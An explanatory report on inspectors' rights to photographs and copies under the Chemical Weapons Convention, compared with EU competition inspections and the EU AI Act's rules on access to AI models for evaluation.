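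According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors would almost certainly record a refusal. Its commentary also notes that individual employees do not strictly have to answer questions, which protects Americans' constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The state must still provide the information that the inspection needs.

A host asked for a photograph has no right to this pause. It can ask for the request in writing, and a sensible team leader might agree, but the escort has to take the picture or refuse. The difference is smaller than it seems, because inspectors cannot force either an answer or a photograph, and a refusal of either can appear in the report.

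### The host says the subject is secret

The host's best protection is the Confidentiality Annex, which lets a state take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidential information, provided it still meets its obligation to demonstrate compliance. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them do their job on time. The host may propose ways to protect sensitive things at any stage of the inspection, and inspectors must consider these proposals but need not accept them.

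The detailed rules on managed access are in Part X of the Verification Annex, which deals with challenge inspections. Other parts extend them to some routine visits. At other organic chemical plants, the host may apply them to the inspected plant itself. At a Schedule 2 site without a facility agreement, they govern access to areas outside the declared plants. Part X permits measures such as hanging a sheet over a panel.

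A host that covers an object must make "every reasonable effort" to show the inspectors that the object has nothing to do with the suspected breach. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it can do this by removing part of the cover, letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway, or using other methods. The host decides how much of the cover to remove. In a routine inspection, where there is no accusation, the host has to show that its declaration is accurate and that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

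The company with the covered panel has several options:

- It can switch off the recipe screen, take the sheet away and let the escort photograph the whole panel.
- It can fold back the sheet to show the labels and gauges, and leave the screen covered.
- It can let one inspector look at the whole panel without a photograph.
- It can leave the sheet in place and show the inspectors the reactor's batch records.

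Switching off the screen would probably satisfy everyone, as long as the inspectors do not need anything on it. Looking without taking a photograph may convince the inspector, but it leaves nothing for readers in The Hague to check. Batch records are the poorest substitute, because the company wrote them and the inspectors could not compare them with the panel. Inspectors may not have access to them at every site. At a Schedule 2 site, the host must give access to records, as appropriate, to show that nobody has diverted the declared chemical. At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors may see records if both sides agree that this would help.

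A company cannot exclude information from an inspection just by calling it secret. In the Policy on Confidentiality, the OPCW (2017) separates information relevant to the treaty from unrelated information, which it divides into what the host reveals, by choice or by accident, and what it withholds. The temperature of the declared reactor is relevant, so the company can have it classified as confidential but still has to demonstrate compliance. The company may withhold the recipe for an unrelated product. But both are on the same panel, and the OPCW accepts that the line between relevant and unrelated information depends on the circumstances.

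Inspectors' right to photographs is weakest in challenge inspections, the kind in which they would be most suspicious. The special rules of Part X override the general ones where they differ, and they make the extent of access and the inspectors' activities negotiable. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site concludes that the host can negotiate restrictions on taking photographs inside the site.

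The host must still allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may also protect national security, but it may not use either reason to conceal a breach. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means.

In a challenge inspection, Part X lets the inspectors themselves photograph and film the exits and the traffic leaving the site, from a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter. The host usually takes the pictures, but this exception is reasonable because a lorry would be gone before an escort could take a second photograph. There are also fewer trade secrets to see on the road outside a plant.

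### An unresolved question about an object

Paragraph 51 gives inspectors another way to get a photograph of the panel. With the sheet in place, it would work like this:

1. An inspector asks the state's representative what the panel is for. The treaty requires inspectors to raise such questions promptly.
2. The representative has to give an explanation during the inspection, for example that the panel controls the heating of the declared reactor.
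3. If that does not settle the question, someone from the host side must photograph the panel on request.
4. If the doubt remains, the inspectors notify headquarters, and the question goes into their report with the host's explanations and any photographs.

The duty to photograph under paragraph 51 applies only to an object or building within the site. Inspectors can ask for an explanation of a gap in the invoices, but the paragraph does not entitle them to a photograph in that case.

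The treaty does not specify who may request the photograph. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the American government reads it as allowing either side to require one. This could help an innocent host. If an inspector thinks the panel has too many valve controls for the process the company described, the host can insist on a picture so that officials in The Hague can judge.

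A photograph under paragraph 51 also has to show only what the object is and what it does, whereas under paragraph 48 inspectors can ask for any detail they need. A photograph of the panel would need to show the labels and the general arrangement of switches and gauges, but probably not the recipe. The company could switch off the screen and still meet its duty.

The treaty does not explicitly state which rule prevails when a host cites confidentiality to refuse a photograph under paragraph 51. But the host's right to protect secrets depends on its demonstrating compliance, and a photograph of a sheet covering a panel would not do that. The better reading is therefore that the host must uncover enough of the panel to show its function, or resolve the question some other way.

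The team also records open questions in its preliminary findings. The OPCW's template for these findings at other organic chemical plants, reproduced in the UK government's guide, has a section for pending issues. There the team records its questions under paragraph 51, the host's clarifications and, if necessary, each side's position. The team leader may also tell the host orally how serious an open issue is, and whether the OPCW might later class it as an "issue requiring further attention" or an "uncertainty". The OPCW decides this in The Hague, so the warning gives the company a last chance to lift the sheet while the inspectors are still there.

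### Keeping a photograph out of the findings

The company may give in and uncover the panel, then regret it. The escort might notice, for example, that the picture shows a handwritten production schedule taped to the side of the panel. The company would then want the team to leave the picture out of its preliminary findings.

Paragraph 11.7 in Part VI of the Policy on Confidentiality covers disputes over a photograph. The OPCW must confirm to the inspected state that the information its inspectors have gathered is relevant to compliance, within the terms of the mandate. It must consult the state fully, both during and after the inspection, and the team must protect the information at whatever classification level the state sets. If the team still maintains after full consultation that the photograph is relevant, the state may not object to its inclusion in the preliminary findings.

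The easiest solution is to take the schedule down and photograph the panel again. The inspectors lose nothing by agreeing, and they are not supposed to keep irrelevant confidential information anyway.

The paragraph applies only to information that the team has already gathered, so inspectors cannot use it to obtain a photograph that the host has refused to take. To keep a picture, they must show that it is relevant to the mandate, not just that it might be interesting. A separate rule, on material the host has not received a copy of, favours the host.

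The Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to put the information in a report into a less sensitive form, if necessary, before sending it to anyone other than the inspected state. After a challenge inspection, the inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days. It can then identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it does not want other governments to see. The OPCW's staff must adopt the state's proposed changes wherever they judge it possible.

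### What happens after a refusal

If the company refuses to lift the sheet at all and its government supports the refusal, the inspectors cannot remove the sheet themselves. They can record what happened, and their report must in any case describe how the state cooperated. The OPCW's report template has a section for this and an annex for the host's comments, so a company with a good reason for refusing, such as a contract requiring it to protect a customer's process, can have that reason recorded.

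A single covered panel would not usually lead the OPCW to record an uncertainty. If the inspectors have examined the reactor, taken samples and balanced the chemical accounts, they can probably reach a conclusion without seeing the panel. An uncertainty is more likely if the company also covered the feed lines, or if its records are missing.

The Director-General must ask the state for clarification about uncertainties and also when its cooperation fell short of the required standard. A refusal can therefore reach the Director-General even if the inspectors were otherwise satisfied. The state might then offer the missing photograph, but it would be of limited value because it would show the panel as it looked weeks later.

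The next step is the Executive Council, which the Director-General must inform without delay if the uncertainties remain or the facts suggest a breach of the treaty. This rule does not mention poor cooperation by itself, so on a strict reading an uncooperative but otherwise unsuspicious host would face nothing worse than a letter from the Director-General. But Article VIII of the treaty also requires the OPCW's staff to tell the Council about problems in doing their work, including doubts about compliance that they could not resolve with the state concerned. Repeated refusals of photographs would seem to count as such a problem.

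The Council must consult the state and can ask it to correct the problem by a deadline. It can also inform all member states, make recommendations, or take the matter to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member state has a seat. In especially grave and urgent cases, it must bring the matter directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. Substantive decisions need 28 votes, two-thirds of the 41 Council members, so a state can escape censure if 14 members don't vote for the censure.

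The Council has used these powers, but in a case about chemical attacks rather than a photograph. In July 2020 it gave Syria 90 days to redress its conduct after investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in 2017. Syria did not comply, and the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

The treaty also sets up a commission to settle confidentiality disputes, but the commission only considers breaches involving both a member state and the OPCW. A government could complain to it about a leaked photograph, but inspectors could not use it to obtain one that a host had refused.

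### Documented disputes

No dispute over a photograph in an OPCW inspection appears to be public. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because inspection reports are confidential, inspectors must keep what they learn secret even after they leave the OPCW, and reports on routine inspections do not automatically go to other member states. Still, serious disputes are probably rare. Britain receives about ten inspections a year, and the UK government reports that most end without incidents or unresolved issues. When escorts and inspectors disagree about a picture, they most likely settle it by taking another.

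The closest public case is a dispute over two gas cylinders from Douma, the site of a suspected chlorine attack in 2018. OPCW investigators wanted to take the cylinders to their headquarters for further examination. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that the Syrian government refused to let them leave the country and later claimed that an Israeli airstrike had destroyed them.

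Despite the refusal, the investigators concluded in January 2023 that Syria's air force had dropped the cylinders, but they had to do so without the further examination they wanted. A photograph is a little safer as evidence, because the inspectors receive their copy at the site and do not depend on the host to preserve the original.

### How much the inspectors' right is worth

If the inspected side refuses to take a photograph that inspectors request, the refusal is recorded, and the record goes to the Director-General and possibly the Council. This is the usual answer to the concern that the inspectors' right to a photograph may mean little when only the inspected side can take it.

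The reply is convincing for an ordinary company, which wants to protect a recipe and can nearly always do that by switching off a screen or moving a sheet. If the company refuses altogether, its government has to explain itself to the OPCW, and in Britain the company risks prosecution.

The reply is less convincing when a government is hiding a weapons programme. Such a government would rather have a report of poor cooperation than a photograph that proves a breach, and it may have enough allies on the Council to avoid anything worse. But the refusal could still lead to more inspections, because the OPCW can inspect a Schedule 2 site twice in a calendar year and any member state could cite the refusal in a request for a challenge inspection.

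Giving the inspectors the camera would not solve this problem. They would still get a picture of a sheet, because the host controls the sheet and the doors, and they have no police powers to override it.

The rule does take up inspectors' time. An escort who is slow or careless, or pretends to be, may need three attempts at each picture, which could use up much of a 24-hour inspection. The Policy on Confidentiality forbids hosts from using its protective procedures to delay an inspection, but it is hard to prove that someone is taking bad photographs on purpose. On the first morning, inspectors should therefore ask for the pictures they expect to be contentious, while there is still time to argue about the sheet or find other evidence.

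## Copies, confidentiality and what may leave the site

An inspector who has read an invoice at a chemical plant may want to write down the tonnage, photocopy the page, or carry the photocopy to The Hague. Each step gives the OPCW better evidence and leaves the company with less control over its information. The rules differ for each step and are more permissive for photographs than for paper records.

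### From seeing a record to taking it away

Paragraph 47 in Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex gives inspectors the right to inspect documents and records "they deem relevant" to their mission. It does not mention copies, but paragraph 48 lets the team keep a copy of every photograph.

| Act | What inspectors may do | What protects the host |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a record | Inspect any record they consider relevant (paragraph 47) | The inspection mandate and managed access |
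| Noting facts from it | Write down what they need for the mandate | A ban on recording unrelated information, and a right to copies of what the team gathers (paragraph 50) |
| Copying it | Keep a copy of every photograph (paragraph 48), with no stated right to copy documents | No stated duty to let inspectors copy documents |
| Taking the copy away | Remove material that they have listed for the host (paragraph 60) | A right to refuse if the host considers the information confidential and has no copy |

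Suppose a plant sold 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical last year. The invoices show the tonnage, but also the customers and the prices. An inspector can add up the invoices, write "12 tonnes sold" and hand them back, and that figure is enough for the mass balance. If the inspector took photocopies, staff in The Hague could catch a mistake in the addition, but the OPCW would then have the company's customer list in its files.

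Inspectors usually seem to take only notes. In the template for preliminary findings reproduced in the UK government's guide, they list the records they reviewed and returned. They use a remarks column for the exceptions, which are documents left on site in a jointly sealed container and documents taken away.

Paragraph 47 is probably best read as letting inspectors ask for a photocopy and letting the host decline, provided the host shows compliance in some other way. Letting the inspectors read the original for as long as they like would often be enough. Paragraph 60 could support an implied right to copies, because it refers to copies of written information that the team has gathered, which suggests that the drafters expected some copying. But they wrote a right to a copy into paragraph 48 and left it out of paragraph 47. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the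 Confidentiality Annex) also limits the confidential information that inspectors remove from a site to the minimum they need.

Notes are harder for a host to control. The treaty makes the team's papers inviolable, like a diplomat's, so an escort cannot search a notebook to enforce the ban on recording unrelated information. The escort has to ask for a copy instead. The OPCW's model agreement for Schedule 1 facilities has a space for procedures for giving the host copies of inspectors' notebooks, so its drafters evidently thought some hosts would want them.

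Nobody can check what an inspector remembers, so the OPCW relies on secrecy agreements. These cover each employee's time at the organisation and the five years after it, but the duty not to disclose confidential information has no time limit.

### The host's copies and the signed list

Paragraph 50 lets the inspected state request copies of the information and data the OPCW has gathered about its facilities. This right isn't limited to photographs or to a single inspection. A company has to request copies through its government, as it does with photographs.

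Paragraph 60 applies even if the host makes no request. When the team presents its preliminary findings, it must also provide "a list of any samples and copies of written information and data gathered" and of other material it will take off-site. This could mean that the team must list both the samples and the copies, or that it must list the samples and hand over the copies themselves. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality refers to "the listed and copied material provided to the inspected State Party", which suggests that the host should get both the list and the copies.

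The list is the host's best chance to see everything that is about to leave the site. At a Schedule 1 facility, the findings must also include the records of seals and the results of any on-site analysis, measurements and inventories. A host that objects to an item should say so before countersigning and have its comments attached.

Information can also leave before anyone has drawn up a list. Inspectors have the right to communicate with headquarters throughout their stay, including in code. In Britain, the team asks for a fax line at the plant so it can send The Hague a situation report at the end of each day. A report that the team has finished the warehouse is harmless, but if it included a reactor's operating temperature, the host's information would leave the plant days before the closing meeting. If the report were in code, an escort could not check it.

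### What has to stay behind

Inspectors are bound to see things unrelated to chemical weapons, and they may not record confidential information of this kind. If they collect it anyway, paragraph 11.5 in Part VI of the Policy on Confidentiality forbids them to pass it on, even within the team. They must return it to the inspected state or destroy it under that state's supervision.

Under paragraph 11.8, anything the team has gathered that is missing from the listed and copied material is "presumed not to be relevant" to the mandate, so the team has to return or destroy it. Inspectors who forget to list a photograph can therefore lose it, even if it is their best evidence. The word "presumed" suggests that they could still argue for keeping it, but the policy has no procedure for doing so. Correcting the list before the closing meeting ends is much easier.

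Under the same paragraph, if the host considers information confidential and has not received a copy of it, the information may not leave the site unless the host agrees. The host does not have to prove that the information is sensitive.

This rule matters more for documents than for photographs. The host already has a copy of every photograph under paragraph 48, so it cannot use paragraph 11.8 to keep a photograph on site. It can only object that the photograph is irrelevant, and the inspectors make the final decision on that under paragraph 11.7. With a page of notes, the team can satisfy the rule by giving the host a copy. A host might refuse the copy to keep its veto, but that would be a poor tactic because the policy forbids hosts to abuse these protections or use them to delay an inspection.

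This right ends once the host receives a photocopy, but the company then knows exactly what the OPCW has. If a drawing later turns up at a competitor, the company can check whether it was one the inspectors took.

The policy defines information broadly enough to include samples, dust, and data on any electronic medium, and it warns that clothes and personal belongings can carry information too. A competitor's laboratory might be able to identify a catalyst from the dust on an inspector's boots. Paragraph 11.8 therefore gives a list of practical remedies, which is not meant to be complete:

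| Remedy in paragraph 11.8 | How it might be used |
|---|---|
| Extra cleaning of inspection equipment | Wiping catalyst dust off a gas detector |
| Changing clothes before or after an activity | Leaving overalls at the exit of a production hall |
| Leaving personal articles outside an area | Putting watches and telephones in a locker |
| Sending equipment to the OPCW under joint seal for decontamination, with a host representative watching if the host asks | Cleaning an instrument that site staff cannot safely take apart |
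| Keeping detachable parts on site if they carry confidential information unrelated to the treaty | Leaving behind a filter or a camera's memory card |
| Keeping the equipment itself on site, once the parties have explored every other possibility | Leaving behind a camera whose internal memory cannot be cleared |

The remedies further down the table place a greater burden on the OPCW. A filter costs little, but a team that leaves its only camera at one plant may not have one for the next. The treaty also makes approved equipment inviolable, so a host cannot confiscate a camera simply by citing paragraph 11.8. The policy requires the two sides to apply these measures within a legal framework that respects this inviolability.

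### Erased drives in Britain

British officials check that the inspectors' drives are blank, and their rule for everything else that leaves the site is stricter than the OPCW's. The OPCW's policy requires the state's consent only for confidential information that the state has no copy of. According to the guide, Britain requires the plant's full consent for any information or document.

This probably causes little trouble because inspectors rarely need to take much. The findings are printed in two copies, one for the OPCW and one for the British authorities, and the team can take the signed paper home. But if a British company refused to release a photograph that the team considered relevant, the escorts could not rely on the guide, because Britain's treaty obligations would still apply. The escorts would have to persuade the company or explain the refusal to the OPCW.

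Checking a drive may miss deleted files that can still be recovered, as on a camera's memory card. The official needs to know how the inspector erased the drive, or watch it being overwritten. Removing the drive and leaving it at the plant would be more certain, and drives are the kind of detachable part that paragraph 11.8 is meant to cover. The findings template has an annex for equipment that either side has asked to leave behind or destroy.

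### Documents and film in Baghdad, 1991

These rules assume that the host wants to protect its secrets but will let the inspectors finish their work. In September 1991, Iraq wanted to stop nuclear inspectors in Baghdad from taking evidence of a weapons programme out of the building.

The UN Security Council ordered inspections in Iraq in April, after the Gulf War, and the IAEA had to start almost at once, as Thorne recounts in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. In August the Council demanded unrestricted access to Iraq's sites and records, but by late September Iraq had still not agreed unconditionally.

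On 23 September 1991, IAEA inspectors made a surprise search of a building in Baghdad and found documents apparently showing that Iraq had been developing nuclear weapons. Iraqi soldiers took the papers and held the team for more than 12 hours, Stars and Stripes (1991) reported. The Security Council's president called it "a very serious incident" in a press statement (UN, 1991).

The team then found a second set of documents and refused to give it up. Iraq would not let the inspectors leave the site with the papers, so they stayed in the car park for four days, according to the *Chronology of Main Events* kept by UNSCOM, the UN commission that oversaw Iraq's disarmament. The inspectors were also holding photographs and videotape they had made during the search.

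Iraq complained to the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff, according to the catalogue summary of the UN's *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991). The objection has some basis, since personnel files contain private details that have no bearing on weapons. But a list of the metallurgists employed at a secret site could help show what the site was for.

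Iraq eventually let the team leave with the documents under pressure from the Security Council, reportedly after the two sides agreed to make a joint inventory of the material. According to a later IAEA report circulated by the UN, an Iraqi letter confirmed the validity of the documents found in September. The inspectors believed that Iraq had done calculations and experiments on a basic weapon but did not yet have a working design.

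The CWC's rules would have prevented parts of this dispute. Iraqi escorts would have taken the photographs and kept a copy of each, so the inspectors would not have held any film that Iraq lacked. The joint inventory closely resembles the list in paragraph 60. Iraq could have asked for copies of the papers before the papers left the site, and once it had them, it could no longer have used paragraph 11.8 to stop the originals from leaving. If the team considered the personnel files relevant after consulting Iraq, Iraq could not have kept them out of the findings.

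An OPCW team would have been in a weaker position on the most important point, though. Paragraph 47 would have let it read the documents but gave it no clear right to copy them, let alone take the originals. Iraq could have refused both, leaving the inspectors with only their notes. Soldiers could not lawfully have taken those notes, because the team's papers are inviolable. It is much less clear that a host's document becomes one of the team's papers when an inspector picks it up.

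An inventory can settle a dispute over what inspectors are holding, but Iraq's main problem was that the documents were genuine. No rule about copies would have persuaded Iraq to let inspectors take them. Iraq gave way under pressure from the Security Council, and an OPCW team in the same standoff would also have needed governments willing to apply pressure.

### Keeping photographs at the plant

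Some material can stay at the site for the OPCW to use again. The Confidentiality Annex allows photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for a particular facility to be kept there "under lock and key". The Policy on Confidentiality expects that "in most inspection scenarios" highly sensitive material of this kind may stay at the site, where inspectors use it only during an inspection. The OPCW does not formally classify this material, but inspectors must protect it as carefully as material in the highest class.

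The model agreement for Schedule 1 facilities allows a "dual control container", which neither side should be able to open alone. Paragraph 48 entitles the team to keep its copy of a photograph but does not specify where, so the two sides can seal the print in the container and record it in the findings.

The arrangement suits photographs that matter mainly to later inspectors. If one team photographs the pipework around a reactor, the next team can open the container three or four years later, stand in the same place and see what has changed. The company never has to send a detailed picture of its plant abroad.

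Leaving photographs under seal at the inspected site works poorly when the evidence is disputed. The Director-General and the Executive Council would have only the team's description of a photograph locked in a factory. The container would also be in the host's own building. A seal would show that someone had opened it, but could not recover a print lost in a fire. Syria's claim that an airstrike destroyed the Douma cylinders shows how hard it can be to check what became of evidence left with the host.

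The rules provide that sensitive material "may" stay on site but do not specify who decides. A facility agreement can settle this in advance. At plants without one, the two sides have to work it out at the closing meeting. A sensible compromise would be to leave general views of the plant in the container and send The Hague any photograph that bears on an open question. If a photograph concerns an unresolved question under paragraph 51, the report must include a copy.

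### The three classes

Once material reaches The Hague, its protection depends partly on its class. The Policy on Confidentiality has three, which differ by the harm that a leak could do to the treaty, a state, a company or an individual:

| Class | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
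| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished information about production processes |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Photographs and plans of a site, process flow diagrams, samples, detailed customer lists |

A state's declarations can fall into any of the three, depending on how sensitive the state considers them.

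The policy puts site photographs in the highest class because it groups them with information that outsiders normally need only during an inspection. The classification also has a practical reason, which is that a photograph captures details nobody chose to record, and a company may not know which of them would interest a competitor.

The state that provides the information chooses its classification, so it can classify a picture of an empty warehouse at a lower level. Until it chooses, inspectors treat sensitive material as Highly Protected. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a limit, and the OPCW cannot lower it without the state's written consent.

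A document takes the class of the most sensitive item in it. The UK government recommends that a plant give the preliminary findings the same class as its declaration, which may well be Restricted or Protected. Including a single Highly Protected photograph would make the whole document Highly Protected. To avoid this, the team can keep the photographs separate, or mark each part of the report with its own class so that the OPCW can distribute the less sensitive parts separately.

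A document's classification determines how staff must handle it, but access depends on whether they need it for their work. Even senior officials have no automatic right to see it. For Highly Protected material, each person's access must be authorised in writing, case by case. The OPCW tells a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. It also files information about plants under codes as far as it can, so that a stray page does not identify the plant.

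Copying is also restricted inside the OPCW. Employees generally need the consent of an authorised senior colleague to copy a Highly Protected document, and that colleague can require someone to supervise the copying. Staff record how many copies they make and number each one. They return surplus copies to a filing clerk, who files or destroys them and records which they did.

Numbering works well for paper, since a missing copy leaves a gap in the sequence. It works less well for digital photographs, which someone can duplicate without leaving a gap. For computer files, the policy relies instead on logging each time an employee opens one and regularly auditing the logs. An audit can show who opened a photograph, but it may not show whether that person also photographed the screen with a phone.

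States collect and deliver confidential papers in person. Under OPCW guidance (2008), a state's accredited representative makes an appointment for inspection documents, and two OPCW employees check the representative's identity card in a designated room. The guidance advises states not to send classified material by email, post, courier or ordinary fax. Each state gets one copy of each confidential paper prepared for a meeting, and OPCW staff may not make the state another copy.

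### When information leaks

The policy defines a breach of confidentiality as any unauthorised disclosure, whether or not it was intentional or caused harm. Mishandling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation even if no information is disclosed. An inspector who left a photograph of a control panel in a hotel room could therefore face discipline even if nobody else saw it.

A state that suspects a leak can make a written allegation, and the Director-General must then investigate. A company cannot start an investigation itself and has to persuade its government to complain. The investigation goes through several stages:

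1. The Director-General reviews the evidence and decides whether there is a case to answer. If there is, and it affects a state's interests, the Director-General informs the Executive Council.
2. The OPCW can restrict a suspected employee's access to information, stop their pay or suspend them while the investigation continues.
3. If the investigation takes longer than three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report.
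4. The final report comes in a full version for those directly involved and an edited version that any member state can request.

Serving staff who leak information face disciplinary measures. For former staff, the OPCW can issue a written censure, bar them from future employment and withhold money from their provident fund. Inspectors normally have immunity from prosecution for their official acts. The Director-General may waive this immunity for a serious breach if the investigation has established who was responsible and someone has suffered damage. A national court could then try the case.

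A company may not recover its losses if its confidential information leaks. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches committed by its staff, and its confidentiality policy leaves any compensation to individual states. If a company's recipe reached a competitor, the company would have to sue whoever leaked or used it, perhaps in a foreign court or after waiting for a waiver of immunity. This helps to explain why companies care so much about what leaves the site.

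If the state is dissatisfied with the Director-General's report, it can ask the treaty's Confidentiality Commission for a hearing. The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, who serve in a personal capacity. It can hear cases about breaches involving both a state and the OPCW, and confidentiality disputes that the Conference of the States Parties refers to it or that two states choose to bring to it.

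The Commission tries mediation first, possibly through a committee of five. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only when both states in a dispute have agreed to arbitration, so a state with a complaint against the OPCW itself cannot get a binding ruling from the Commission.

It is unclear whether the Commission has ever decided a case. Its annual reports to the Conference should show this, because they must include the number of disputes it has resolved by mediation or arbitration and as much about the outcomes as confidentiality allows.

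## How inspectors copy digital records today

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host takes the photographs, and inspectors have no clear right to copy a document. By contrast, when the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), suspects a company of fixing prices or otherwise breaking competition law, its officials search the company's computers, copy what they need and give the company a duplicate. The EU's newer rules for AI models give the Commission access to much more sensitive material, such as source code, but contain far less detail on copies.

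### A competition inspection, step by step

Regulation 1/2003 is the EU's main law on competition investigations. According to the European Commission's *Inspections* page, it lets officials enter a company's premises, examine its records, take copies, seal rooms and records, and question staff. The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections* (2024) describes how they do this when the Commission has ordered an inspection by formal decision, which the company must obey:

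1. **Arrival.** The inspectors hand over a certified copy of the decision. They don't have to justify it. The company may call a lawyer, but the inspectors will accept only a short delay.
2. **Securing the evidence.** Staff must preserve all records from this moment. The inspectors can require them to block user accounts, disconnect computers from the network and provide administrator access.
3. **Search.** The inspectors may search servers, laptops, phones and cloud services, including private phones that employees use for work if the phones are on the premises. Their forensic software makes an exact duplicate of the data, including deleted files it can recover, and they search the duplicate.
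4. **Review.** The company looks through the files that the inspectors have provisionally selected. It can object that a file is legally privileged, contains sensitive personal data or is unrelated to the investigation.
5. **Export.** The company receives a data carrier, such as a USB stick, with all the files in the final selection, and the inspectors ask it to sign the list. They take two identical copies on encrypted carriers.
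6. **Wiping.** The inspectors erase their own forensic storage so thoroughly that no known technique could reconstruct the data. They return any equipment the company lent them without wiping it.

Company representatives may watch throughout but may not interfere. The inspectors can also ask the company's staff to run commands on its systems, much as OPCW inspectors ask site staff to open a valve, and can then demand log files showing how the staff did it. Unlike OPCW inspectors who want a photograph, they can do the work themselves if they doubt the result. They may borrow the company's cables, screens and storage, but the company cannot insist that they use them.

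The Commission's inspectors often take more than they need. If one attachment to an email is relevant, they may export the email with all its attachments and separate them later. They can also export documents that contain business secrets. The Commission's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, and if another party later seeks access to the case file, the company can identify its secrets and supply an edited version. A chemical company can often withhold a sensitive document that it has not copied for the OPCW, but a company under a competition inspection has to rely on the Commission to protect such a document.

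The European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstructing an inspection. In 2012 it fined two Czech energy companies a total of €2.5 million, partly because they had failed to block an email account, according to the legal news site Mondaq. An employee had also asked the IT department to divert incoming emails from blocked accounts, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2013).

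### Sealed envelopes

If inspectors don't finish searching a large data set before they leave, the Commission can take a copy of the unsearched data to Brussels in a sealed envelope. It invites the company to attend when officials open the envelope and search the contents. The company can reclaim extra costs that result only from continuing the work in Brussels.

The Commission can also return the envelope unopened, or ask the company to keep it safe until the inspectors make another announced visit. The last option resembles the dual control container at some chemical sites. It requires the inspectors to make a second journey but keeps the unsearched data at the company.

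Under the 2013 version of the note, the company was to receive a duplicate of the sealed data, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog reported at the time. Under the 2024 version, it receives a duplicate only of the final selection. This change matters less than it would in a chemical inspection, because the company normally still has the original files. But a duplicate made on the day would be the simplest way to settle a dispute over whether the envelope held the same data as the original drive.

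### The Nexans case

Nexans, a French cable manufacturer, challenged this practice in court. On the fourth and final day of an inspection in 2009, officials copied an employee's hard drive and took the data to Brussels, according to the law firm Stibbe. The Commission later found that 11 producers of high-voltage power cables had operated a cartel. It fined them €302 million in total, including €70.6 million for Nexans, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman.

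Nexans argued that the inspectors could not copy the drive and certain emails without first examining them properly, and that the Commission had no right to continue the inspection in its own offices. The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected these arguments, and the Court of Justice dismissed Nexans's appeal on 16 July 2020, according to a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, *CJEU Case C-606/18 P / Judgment*, 2020).

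Regulation 1/2003 gives the Commission separate powers to examine records and to take copies. The Court treated duplicating a drive as a step in examining it, so the inspectors did not have to read each file before copying it. The regulation also does not confine the examination to the company's premises, but the Commission needs a good reason to move the work to Brussels, such as making the inspection more effective or sparing the company a longer disruption. The Commission may put only relevant documents in its file.

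The ruling makes sense for a hard drive, which may hold hundreds of thousands of files that nobody could sort in four days, but it means that unrelated material leaves the building for a while. OPCW inspectors are not even allowed to record confidential information unrelated to their mandate, so they could not take a whole drive and sort it later in The Hague.

### Legally privileged documents

EU law protects a company's communications with independent lawyers about its defence, but not its emails with lawyers it employs. If a company claims privilege for a document and refuses to let the inspectors glance at it, the inspectors may put a copy in a sealed envelope. In 2007, in a case brought by the chemicals group Akzo Nobel, the General Court ruled that the Commission may not read the document until it has formally rejected the claim and the company has had a chance to go to court.

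Privileged files have less protection when inspectors copy a whole drive. According to the law firm CMS, the inspectors may copy a storage medium that contains privileged files, decide in Brussels which files are privileged, and delete those from the copy. The company's lawyers can attend, but the officials who assess a privilege claim work for the institution that is investigating the company.

Companies cannot challenge every step of a European Commission investigation separately. In *Alcogroup and Alcodis v European Commission* (2019), two Belgian ethanol companies complained about how inspectors handled privileged papers and about the Commission's refusal to suspend its investigation. The Court of Justice dismissed their appeal because the refusal was only a preparatory step, which they could not challenge by itself.

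### What the EU can demand from AI developers

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission can require documents and information from these providers. Its AI Office can evaluate a model when that information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. For an evaluation, the Commission may request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use it) or by other technical means, including access to source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The request must state its purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing. Providers that fail to comply can be fined up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

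The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August. The access may extend to:

- source code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the system's internal state while it is running, which the Commission may inspect and modify
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

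The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions entering a building, so the access is to a system rather than a site inspection.

The regulation doesn't specify whether access to the weights includes a right to copy them. If some employees can download the weights, "all levels of access" could cover a download, but the Commission would have to explain why it couldn't run its tests on the provider's own machines. That would be hard to explain for most evaluations.

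The regulation has no counterpart to the signed export list or the company's duplicate. It also lets the Commission require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. There is good reason for this, since a provider that saw the test questions could train the model to pass them. But without logs, the provider may be unable to tell which files the officials opened or copied. A narrower rule would let the provider keep an encrypted log that neither side could read until the evaluation was over.

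Confidentiality depends mainly on Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts who carry out evaluations have the same duties.

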